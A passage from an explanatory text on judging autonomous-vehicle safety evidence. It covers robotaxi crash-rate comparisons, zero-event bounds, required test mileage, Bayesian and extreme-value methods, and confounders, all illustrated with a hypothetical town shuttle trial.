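Crashes are closer to harm than any of these proxies, but a crash rate still depends on what counts as a crash. *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* (Electrek, January 2026) counted nine crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA from its Austin robotaxi service between July and November 2025. Electrek took the distance, about 500,000 miles, from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash nine times as often.

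The two rates cover different events. NHTSA requires companies to report all known crashes of highly automated vehicles, including those not reported to the police. Tesla's nine included a collision with a fixed object in a parking lot and another while reversing at 6 mph, crashes that many human drivers would not report. Electrek therefore gave a second human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles, which includes an estimate of unreported crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.5 crashes over the same distance, so the robotaxis crashed 3.6 times as often.

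Electrek gave no source for the 200,000 miles, but the figure is consistent with an NHTSA estimate, cited in the notes to Tesla's own safety report, that people do not report 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. If every crash caused only property damage, police would learn of 40 per cent of crashes, and one reported crash per 500,000 miles would mean one crash of any kind per 200,000 miles. If three in ten police-reported crashes caused an injury, the human figure would be about 228,000 miles and the ratio would be 4.1.

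The robotaxis' mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) put the fleet at about 700,000 paid miles through November, well above Electrek's figure, and counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January. It compared them with Tesla's own figure for people driving Teslas, one minor collision per 229,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used the same totals and warned that the human benchmarks count different kinds of crash. The table shows how many times the human rate the robotaxis' rate would be for each combination:

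| Robotaxi record | Police-reported crashes (one per 500,000 miles) | Tesla's minor collisions (one per 229,000 miles) | Estimate with unreported crashes (one per 200,000 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 crashes in 500,000 miles | 9.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 9 crashes in 700,000 miles | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 14 crashes in 800,000 miles | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The robotaxis have a higher crash rate in every cell, even though each vehicle in Electrek's figures carried a safety monitor who could intervene. The police-reported column is the least fair comparison, and without it the ratios range from 2.6 to 4.1. The same difference in reporting affects comparisons between human drivers and Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. Even a well-matched ratio measures only how often the vehicles crash. Electrek lists an injury for only one of the nine crashes, and it was minor. Tesla withheld the descriptions of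 all nine, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous they were or who caused them.

Tesla's later figures concern injuries and leave out minor contacts. In July 2026, the company cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That phrase means little unless Tesla defines "notable".

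Tesla's October safety report was more precise. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without an employee on board between 22 January and 18 October and injured nobody, while Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. This rule is reasonable for a claim about injuries that robotaxis cause, provided that the human estimate follows it too.

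By November, NHTSA's file contained 43 crash reports for Tesla robotaxis. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. A contact at 1 mph rarely hurts anyone, so it is possible that none of the 43 crashes injured anyone. Dividing 43 by 3.1 million miles would not give a meaningful crash rate, because Tesla's mileage leaves out trips with a safety monitor on board. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its staff wrote using AI, describes one of the 43 crashes as happening on such a trip. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's blog post, reports that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. That comparison is also valid only if the crashes and the miles come from the same trips.

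A company can also change a crash rate by redefining its categories. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined Tesla's figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla originally published two rates for driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and one without them. In January 2023 it replaced them with a single rate. A combined rate should lie between the two it combines, but in eight of 11 quarters the new rate was higher than both. For the third quarter of 2019, the original rates were 37.0 and 54.9 crashes per 100 million miles, and the combined rate was 64.1. Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and crashes in which no airbag or other restraint deployed. Goodall could not tell from the published data why the combined rate was higher, but a higher rate without Autopilot makes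 driving with Autopilot look safer.

### Task success and safety in robot tests

In robotics, the most convenient measure is often whether the robot completed its task, but this leaves out what the robot did along the way. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) scored task success and safety separately in *EAST*, a method for testing robots in simulation. They tested two learned control programs on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including handing over a block and opening a microwave door. They then injected faults in eight ways, for example by swapping the objects in an instruction, delaying commands or making the robot let go too early. They used a set of rules to check the simulator's records for safety violations, whether or not the robot completed the task.

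In the main comparison, EAST had a budget of 600 tests. Of these, 515 were valid, meaning that the fault had occurred and the records were good enough to judge the outcome. The robot violated a safety requirement in 182 of the valid tests. It still completed its task in 82 of them, so an assessor who looked only at task success would have passed 45 per cent of the unsafe runs. Task failure was also a poor sign of danger. In a separate experiment with 1,600 injected faults, the robot failed its task without any safety violation 370 times.

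The 82 unsafe successes are about 16 per cent of the valid tests. This is not an estimate of how often robots behave unsafely in ordinary work, because Tian and colleagues injected the faults deliberately. They recorded no violations in 600 runs without an injected fault.

They discuss the limits of their safety measure under construct validity. The rules use only what the simulator records, so they leave out physical quantities it does not model, long-term effects and questions that need a value judgement. In one unsafe success, a robot given an altered instruction released a container too far from its correct position on a plate (the limits were 5 centimetres horizontally and 3 vertically) and later completed the task. Whether the misplaced container was dangerous depends on what was in it and who was nearby. The results are strong evidence that task success and rule-based safety scores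 diverge, but weaker evidence that all 82 runs would have endangered someone.

### The dispute over net risk

A net risk figure compares the total harm caused by automated vehicles, usually measured in deaths, with the harm from human driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues against relying on this figure.

Koopman and Widen trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. In another influential proposal that year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued for deploying vehicles that are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen read this as a claim that any measurable fall in deaths makes it imperative to deploy sooner. Under a more radical version, extra deaths now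 are acceptable if faster development prevents more deaths later.

There is a good case for using net risk to measure safety. It counts harm directly, so nobody has to show that a proxy predicts harm. It gives every death the same weight, and a developer cannot improve it by shifting deaths from one group to another.

This indifference to who dies is one of Koopman and Widen's main objections. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, and every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. The net figure improves greatly in both cases, yet they doubt that society would accept either. They propose judging automated vehicles by several criteria together:

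- less harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions
- no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups
- no driving that would count as negligent in a person
- conformity with the industry's safety standards
- compliance with regulations on specific dangerous features
- attention to ethics and equity

They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a net figure leads people to credit the wrong cause. Suppose automated vehicles have 10 per cent fewer fatal crashes than the general fleet, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might be worse than a person driving the same vehicle, and the net figure would not show it.

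A practical objection is that deaths are too rare to measure early. Koopman and Widen cite a US rate of one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles. Their broader list worsens the shortage of data in one respect, because dividing the few deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and passengers leaves even fewer in each group.

A defender of net risk could answer that the vehicles in the school-bus case still save lives, and that keeping them off the road until someone fixes the fault would cause more deaths than it prevented. On this view, the distribution of harm is a reason to improve the vehicle but does not make it less safe. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "safe" means. Even the German commission did not rely on the net figure alone, since it also called for minimising the risk to vulnerable road users.

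A safety case can avoid much of the problem by wording its claims carefully. Net risk is the right measure for the claim "The shuttles kill fewer people per kilometre than human-driven buses". It is not enough for the claim "The shuttles are acceptably safe", because the people who have to accept the risk may reasonably ask who bears it and whether the shuttles obey the law.

### The town shuttle's pedestrian detector

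The detector's recall of 99.4 per cent is relevant to only one part of safety, the risk to pedestrians, and only indirectly, since the shuttle must also brake in time. A reader may take the claim that the shuttle "detects pedestrians reliably" to mean that pedestrians are safe around it.

Average recall could hide a group at much higher risk. If children made up 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test images and 40 of the 60 that the detector missed, its recall would be 99.8 per cent for adults but only 92 per cent for children.

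The timing of the misses also matters. Suppose the images are frames from a video recorded at ten frames per second, and the shuttle travels at 30 km/h, or about 0.8 metres per frame. The 60 misses could involve 60 people, each missed in a single frame, which would do little harm. They could also involve six people, each missed for a full second. In that second the shuttle travels 8.3 metres, more than it needs to stop on a dry road.

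Recall can therefore rise while the danger grows. If engineers retrain the detector and it misses 30 pedestrians instead of 60, its recall improves to 99.7 per cent. But if the old version missed five people directly in front of the shuttle and the new one misses ten, the new version is more dangerous. Engineers can also raise recall by making the detector classify objects as pedestrians more readily. The shuttle would then brake more often for signs and shadows, which recall does not measure, and standing passengers might fall.

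A better measure would compare the distance at which the detector first recognises each pedestrian who enters the shuttle's path with the distance the shuttle needs to stop. The developer should report the results separately for children, for people partly hidden by parked cars and for poor light. The claim could then read, "The detector recognises pedestrians who enter the shuttle's path early enough for the shuttle to stop." This claim is narrower than the original, but the evidence would address it.

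### Evidence that a measure represents safety

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, describes three kinds of evidence from psychometrics that also suit a safety case. *Content validity* is how fully the measure covers the concept. *Convergent and discriminant evidence* shows whether the measure agrees with related measures and differs from unrelated ones. *Criterion validity* is how well the measure correlates with an outside standard, which for a safety measure is harm.

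To show coverage, the developer needs, for each part of safety, either a measure or a statement that the claim excludes it. The developer can check the measures by considering how a system that should fail would score. Caban cites a study of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline-booking tasks. Similarly, a shuttle that never left its depot would have no collisions, injuries or infractions, so the developer needs to report those counts with the distance driven in the conditions that the claim names.

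Checking whether a safety measure agrees with other evidence requires a second measure with different weaknesses. To find out whether the town shuttle's attendants logged a smaller share of incidents after the software fix, the developer could compare their log with automatic records of hard braking, footage from cameras at crossings and complaints from residents. If hard braking stayed the same while logged incidents fell from 26 to 12, reduced logging would be a plausible explanation. The log would also be suspect if the number of incidents recorded varied more with the attendant on duty than with the traffic.

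Predicting harm is the hardest requirement to meet. The developer could run the detector on recordings of the 38 logged incidents and on a sample of uneventful trips. If late detection is no more common before the incidents, improving the detector is unlikely to prevent many of them. This comparison could only link the detector to incidents. The trial had no injuries in 400,000 km, so it cannot show that either measure predicts them. For that, the developer would need crash data from larger fleets with similar vehicles and streets. Without such data, the safety case should list the link between the proxy and harm as an assumption, and the developer should test it against collisions and injuries as they occur in service.

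## Checking conclusion validity: do the numbers support the claim?

The ten town shuttles drove 400,000 km without injuring anyone, but their true injury rate may still be above zero. Shuttles that injured someone once every million kilometres on average would have a 67 per cent chance of finishing the trial without an injury. To check conclusion validity, a reviewer works out how high the true rate could plausibly be, given the record, and compares it with the rate in the claim.

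### The zero-event bound

Suppose that injuries happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. They then follow a Poisson process, and the probability of no injury in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This probability falls as λ rises. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of λ at which it reaches 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n

For the shuttles, n is 0.4 million km, so the bound is about 7.5 injuries per million km. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such trials would include at least one injury. The trial is good evidence against a rate of ten per million km, but it cannot exclude a rate of seven.

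The bound limits how often a bad system would pass the test. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 7.5. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two statements have radically different meanings. Calculating the probability that these particular shuttles are good also requires an assumption about how likely that was before the trial.

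The same formula appears in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise from the limits of sensors and software rather than from faults. The standard does not require any particular confidence level, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out, and its own example uses 67 per cent. The car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for components. The choice makes a large difference to what the shuttles' developer could report from the same trial:

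| Confidence level | Multiplier in the formula | Upper bound for the shuttles (injuries per million km) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| 67% | 1.11 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 11.5 |

### How far a vehicle has to drive

Rearranging the formula gives the distance needed to demonstrate a target rate. Suppose the town's human-driven buses have one injury collision per 3.85 million km. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the shuttles do no worse, the developer needs 2.996 × 3.85 million, or about 11.5 million km, without an injury collision, which is 29 times the distance driven in the trial.

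The benchmark may be uncertain too. If the figure for the buses comes from two collisions in 7.7 million km, its 95 per cent interval runs from one collision per 1.1 million km to one per 32 million km. A developer who treats the rate of one collision per 3.85 million km as exact will understate the uncertainty of the comparison.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

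One death raises the required mileage. If m is the number of deaths expected at the benchmark rate, the probability of at most one death is e^(−m)(1 + m). That probability is 5 per cent when m is 4.74, so the vehicles would need about 435 million miles. With two deaths they would need 578 million.

These distances are only enough to set an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Precision depends on the number of deaths observed, so a safer vehicle has to drive further to reach the same precision.

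Claims about more frequent outcomes need much less driving to support them. Against the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-event requirement is 3.9 million miles. In Tesla's October 2026 figures, zero injury crashes in 3.1 million miles give an upper bound of 0.97 per million miles, while Tesla's own estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9. If both figures are counted by the same rules, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Adding the crash that Tesla excluded would raise the bound to 1.5, still below the human estimate. The weak points of Tesla's claim are therefore its counting rules and its choice of benchmark rather than its sample size.

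### Rates too low to show by testing

Regulators require some aircraft functions to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the zero-event formula, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 342,000 years on one test rig or 342 years on a thousand. Engineers often put the practical limit of software testing at one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, because realistic test conditions are hard to create. Showing even those rates takes between 3 and 34 years of failure-free running on a single rig.

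Two papers established this limit in 1993. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argues that ordinary statistical methods require excessive amounts of testing for life-critical software. It also rejects reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's falling failure rate during repair, as a solution. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argues that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini recalled that the requirement of fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their paper.

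According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because its writers found no available method whose results they could trust.

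In aviation, engineers make up the difference with a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could make it fail. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer to guard the learned component with simpler, conventionally engineered systems. These guards often need learned perception themselves, for example to find other vehicles on the road.

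Road targets are less demanding. At 25 mph, the American death rate in 2013 works out to about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, about 270 times the aviation limit. A large fleet could drive the necessary miles in service, but a developer who needs the evidence before launch faces much the same problem as the aircraft engineer.

### Software updates and clustered events

A pooled record is misleading if the injury rate changes partway through. The bound of 7.5 injuries per million km comes from pooling versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the shuttle's software as if they were one system. Version 3.1 drove only 100,000 km, and the bound is 30 per million km based on that distance alone.

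The developer could argue that the earlier kilometres still count because the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving the new version would need, depending on how sure the assessor is of this. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough, given some prior confidence in that version, to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, another 19 million if the assessor is 99 per cent sure, and another 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent sure. Zhao and colleagues also considered fitting a trend to past disengagements. They found this useful for planning but argued against basing safety decisions on the extrapolation.

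The formula also assumes that events are independent. One bus crash can injure six people, so a developer should count injury collisions rather than injured people when calculating a bound. The same assumption matters for the drop from 26 logged incidents to 12 after the software fix. If incidents are independent and the fix changed nothing, 38 incidents would split at least this unevenly about 3.4 per cent of the time. The estimated reduction is 54 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 79 per cent. But if ten of the 26 earlier incidents happened on one afternoon at the same badly placed roadworks, counting them as a single event would leave 17 incidents against 12, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 46 per cent of the time.

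Repeated images have the same effect on the pedestrian detector's recall estimate. With 10,000 unrelated pedestrians, a recall of 99.4 per cent has an interval of roughly 99.2 to 99.5 per cent. If the set instead contains 500 people in 20 images each, and the detector finds each person in either all 20 images or none, the 60 misses come from only three people. The interval widens to 98.3 to 99.9 per cent. Neither interval accounts for errors from wrongly labelled images or from a set that doesn't represent the town.

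Simulations can exaggerate the sample size even more. Two million independent runs without a collision would give an upper bound of 1.5 collisions per million runs. If the runs are small variations on 1,000 scenarios, and the outcome hardly varies within each scenario, the bound is closer to three per thousand. Two papers deal with dependence between tests directly: *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

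### Stopping rules and multiple comparisons

Suppose a developer plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs. The developer then continues to 435 million miles, the distance that allows for one death, and stops there if nobody else has died. Each distance is correct for a test planned that way from the start, but using both gives the fleet two chances to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If the developer allows a third attempt, at 578 million miles with two deaths, that fleet would pass 9.4 per cent of the time.

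For this reason, Betschinske and colleagues do not allow a conventional test to be extended. If the hazardous event occurs before the planned distance is complete, the vehicle has failed, and the developer may have to modify it and start again. Sequential tests let the developer check the data repeatedly. The best known, by Abraham Wald, compares how well two failure rates fit the record after each event and stops when one fits sufficiently better. Even when no events occur, it rarely passes a vehicle sooner than the zero-event test. At 99 per cent confidence, it can do so only if the developer accepts a more than 92 per cent chance of rejecting a vehicle that meets the stricter rate. Its main advantage is that an unexpected event does not force a restart.

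Searching through many measures creates a similar problem. If a developer compares 20 independent measures before and after a software update that changed nothing, the probability that at least one shows a difference at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. The shuttle's drop in incidents, which had a probability of 3.4 per cent, would meet the 5 per cent threshold if it were the only planned comparison, but would miss the 0.5 per cent threshold if it were one of ten. A reader who sees only the successful comparison cannot make this correction.

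### "No significant difference" and "equally safe"

A test has low power if it would probably miss a real difference. At the buses' rate, 400,000 km would produce 0.1 injury collisions on average, so the shuttles' record of zero does not differ significantly from the buses'. But shuttles ten times as dangerous as the buses would also complete the trial without an injury collision 35 per cent of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the two are equally safe.

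The opposite mistake is to treat an inconclusive result as evidence that a vehicle is no better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock considered vehicles whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human rate. After 5 billion miles, a test would have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take 11 billion miles. If the true improvement were 5 per cent, it would take 215 billion.

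A developer who wants to claim that two systems are about equally safe should use a non-inferiority test. The developer decides beforehand how much worse the new system may be, then checks whether the upper bound on its rate is within that margin. If the town accepted shuttles with up to 1.5 times the buses' rate of injury collisions, the shuttles would need to drive 7.7 million km without such a collision, instead of 11.5 million. The required distance is shorter because the town accepts a higher risk, so the town should agree to the margin before anyone sees the results.

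### Conservative Bayesian inference

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing. They found several had potential, but each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could replace road testing entirely. Every reduction in testing also depends on an extra assumption that the safety case has to justify.

In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor expresses what they knew before the test as a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces no failures, the bound depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior gives the same bound as the zero-event formula. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and would lower the shuttles' bound from 7.5 to 4.8 injuries per million km without any further driving. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat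 prior until the field agrees on how to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. Before road testing, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional means. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

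In the worst case, the vehicle has a 90 per cent chance of just meeting the engineering goal and a 10 per cent chance of being slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that it meets the goal therefore start at 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a vehicle that meets the goal is more likely to drive that mile without one. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the distance in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets the goal needs 476 million miles.

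Most of the confidence in the favourable case predated the road test. An assessor who started at 95 per cent would need no test miles. The reviewer should therefore examine the evidence for the initial 90 per cent at least as closely as the driving record. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of safety faults, though this is hard to answer for a new kind of vehicle.

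The method also requires more driving than the RAND calculation once there have been deaths. For a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, with 43 deaths on the record, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND calculation. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. Zhao and colleagues add that a prior that is conservative for one purpose can be optimistic for another. The worst case for the probability of meeting a target differs from the worst case for the average failure rate, so an assessor who switches between these measures has to recalculate the worst case.

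### Extreme value theory

To estimate a collision rate from near misses, engineers choose a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme values and extend it to the point of contact.

Suppose the shuttles stopped less than 3 metres from a pedestrian 200 times during the trial, less than 2 metres away 20 times and less than 1 metre away twice. If the count keeps falling tenfold with each metre closer, the expected number of collisions in 400,000 km is 0.2, or one per 2 million km. This estimate uses every near miss, whereas the zero-event bound treats a shuttle that stopped 10 centimetres short the same as one that stopped 10 metres short.

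According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues applied the theory to recordings of ordinary driving and produced collision estimates that agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than a conventional test. But the estimates varied considerably with the near-miss measure and other choices in the analysis, and Betschinske and colleagues found no established criteria for choosing the measure.

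The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. That is plausible for late braking. The assumption fails if the shuttle does not detect a person in a dark coat at all, because it will then hit the person at full speed without a series of increasingly near misses beforehand. A safety case that uses this method needs separate evidence about such failures.

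### BMW's component-level approach

Another way to reduce the data needed is to test components separately and calculate the whole vehicle's risk from the results. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road.

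They illustrate the saving with three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar. The vehicle brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability by adding one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vehicle fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is

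p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 91,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design reduces the amount of data by a factor of about 100.

This factor comes from an invented example and is not a measured saving on the BMW product. Werling and colleagues say they sacrificed some realism in their numbers for clarity. The result of one in 91,000 is an average estimate rather than a 95 per cent upper bound, so it is not directly comparable with figures from the zero-event formula.

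The saving depends on the camera and lidar failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds both sensors in one encounter in 2,000. The vehicle would then fail to brake in at least one encounter in 2,000, about 46 times the calculated rate. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no such case, so the results could look the same as before. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant software in 1993, arguing that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low.

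Werling and colleagues identify conditions that affect several parts of the system and include them in the risk model, so they do not rely on independence throughout. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the vehicle needs to stop. They acknowledge that dependence is difficult to estimate from rare failures. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, had earlier recommended designing critical systems with few interacting components whose failures engineers can model simply. Such a design makes the model easier to check, but someone still has to justify leaving out a dependence.

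In another of their examples, Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters with a vehicle intruding into the lane and estimate an injury probability of 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus 1.1. This interval covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running ten million encounters would make it ten times narrower without adding any information about real sensors or roads.

### Evidence for a numerical claim

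The developer should state a target rate and a confidence level before collecting the data. For the town shuttles, the target could be fewer than 0.26 injury collisions per million km, the buses' rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The safety case should then report the distance driven by each software version and in each mode of operation:

| Record | Distance | Injury collisions | 95% upper bound per million km |
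|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 with attendants | 300,000 km | 0 | 10 |
| Version 3.1 with attendants | 100,000 km | 0 | 30 |
| Version 3.1 without attendants | 0 km | None possible | No bound |

The trial provides no direct evidence for the last row, which is how the town wants to operate the shuttles. Even the bound for version 3.1 with attendants is 115 times the target. To add the distance from version 3.0, the developer has to argue separately in the safety case that the update made nothing worse. The distances and counts must also be accurate, which is the subject of *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

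An analysis plan that the developer dates and fixes before the trial protects against later choices made to suit the results. It should specify what counts as an event, how to count several events with one cause, the main comparison, the distance at which the trial ends, and what happens after an injury or a software update. For learned components, Werling and colleagues add that the validation data must be separate from the development data, and they recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data.

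Every rate needs an interval, as in published studies of Waymo's crashes, and so does the human benchmark. For the software fix, the safety case should report a 54 per cent reduction in incidents, with an interval from 5 to 79 per cent, and state how many other measures the developer compared. For injuries, it could say, "Version 3.1 drove 100,000 km with attendants and injured nobody, which is consistent with any rate up to 30 injury collisions per million km."

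## Checking internal validity: did the claimed cause produce the result?

Even if the town shuttle's drop from 26 logged incidents to 12 was not due to chance, something other than the software fix may have caused it. To check internal validity, a reviewer asks what would have happened without the claimed cause (the counterfactual) and then looks for other explanations for the result.

### Three causal claims and their diagrams

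Safety cases often make a causal claim with a single verb, such as "prevents", "removed" or "ensures". A small diagram makes these claims easier to check. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing may directly affect another.

*"The monitor prevents collisions."* The counterfactual is the same encounter with the monitor switched off.

```
Driving software ──┐
Braking monitor ───┼──> Shuttle brakes ──> No collision
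Attendant ─────────┘
```

The monitor acts only when an object is within 10 metres, and the driving software normally brakes earlier, so most of the pedestrians the shuttle avoided would have been safe without the monitor. The developer can credit the monitor only with encounters in which neither the driving software nor the attendant would have stopped the shuttle in time.

*"The fix removed the fault."* The counterfactual is the same autumn weeks with the old software. The developer compared them with late summer instead.

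```
        ┌──> Software version ─────────┐
Date ───┼──> Pedestrians on the loop ──┼──> Logged incidents
        └──> Attendants' logging ──────┘
```

The date is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the result. Recorded incidents could fall after mid-September because the tourists had left or because the attendants were tired of filling in forms, even if the new software changed nothing.

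Regression to the mean is another possibility, because engineers tend to act after a bad spell. Suppose ten crossings are equally dangerous and average three incidents a month each. The worst of the ten in any given month will have about six. That crossing will probably have about three the next month, whether or not the developer repaints it.

*"The automated driver, not its easier routes, explains the lower crash rate."* The counterfactual is human drivers making the same trips.

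```
                     ┌──> Automated or human driver ──┐
Route and weather ───┤                                ├──> Crashes
                     └────────────────────────────────┘
```

A company chooses where its vehicles drive and may suspend the service in heavy rain. Route and weather therefore affect both whether a vehicle is driving itself and how likely it is to crash.

### Attendants and remote staff

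The attendants on the town's shuttles may have prevented injuries in less obvious ways than pressing the stop button. For instance, pedestrians may have waited for a nod from a person in uniform before crossing. Because the shuttles never drove without attendants, no statistical adjustment of the trial data can show what would happen if the town removed them.

Attendants can also distort comparisons between software versions. If the developer assigned its most experienced staff to watch version 3.1, their experience would affect how many incidents happened and how many they logged.

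Many driverless services have no attendant in the vehicle but employ remote staff who give guidance when the software cannot determine what to do. The software may then be credited in the safety case with avoiding an incident that the staff prevented. Bad guidance may also cause an incident.

### A count that rises while the rate falls

The number of incidents also depends on exposure, meaning how often the shuttles had an opportunity for one. Suppose cameras at the crossings count how many pedestrians the shuttles meet, and the town extends the trial into the next summer with more shuttles, still with attendants on board. The figures in this table other than the original 26 and 12 incidents and their distances are new inventions:

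| Period | Distance | Pedestrians met | Incidents | Per 100,000 km | Per 1,000 pedestrians met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late summer, version 3.0 | 100,000 km | 52,000 | 26 | 26 | 0.50 |
| Autumn, version 3.1 | 100,000 km | 30,000 | 12 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Next summer, version 3.1 | 300,000 km | 156,000 | 62 | 21 | 0.40 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had more than doubled since the fix, from 26 to 62, although the rate per pedestrian had fallen by a fifth. The developer's original claim would be misleading in the other direction. At the old rate, 30,000 pedestrians would have produced 15 incidents in the autumn, so smaller crowds account for 11 of the 14 incidents by which the total fell. The remaining difference, between 15 and 12, is small enough to be due to chance.

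### Waymo's school-bus recall

In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after a media report described a robotaxi in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus near students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet at an estimated 2,000 vehicles, driving about two million miles a week.

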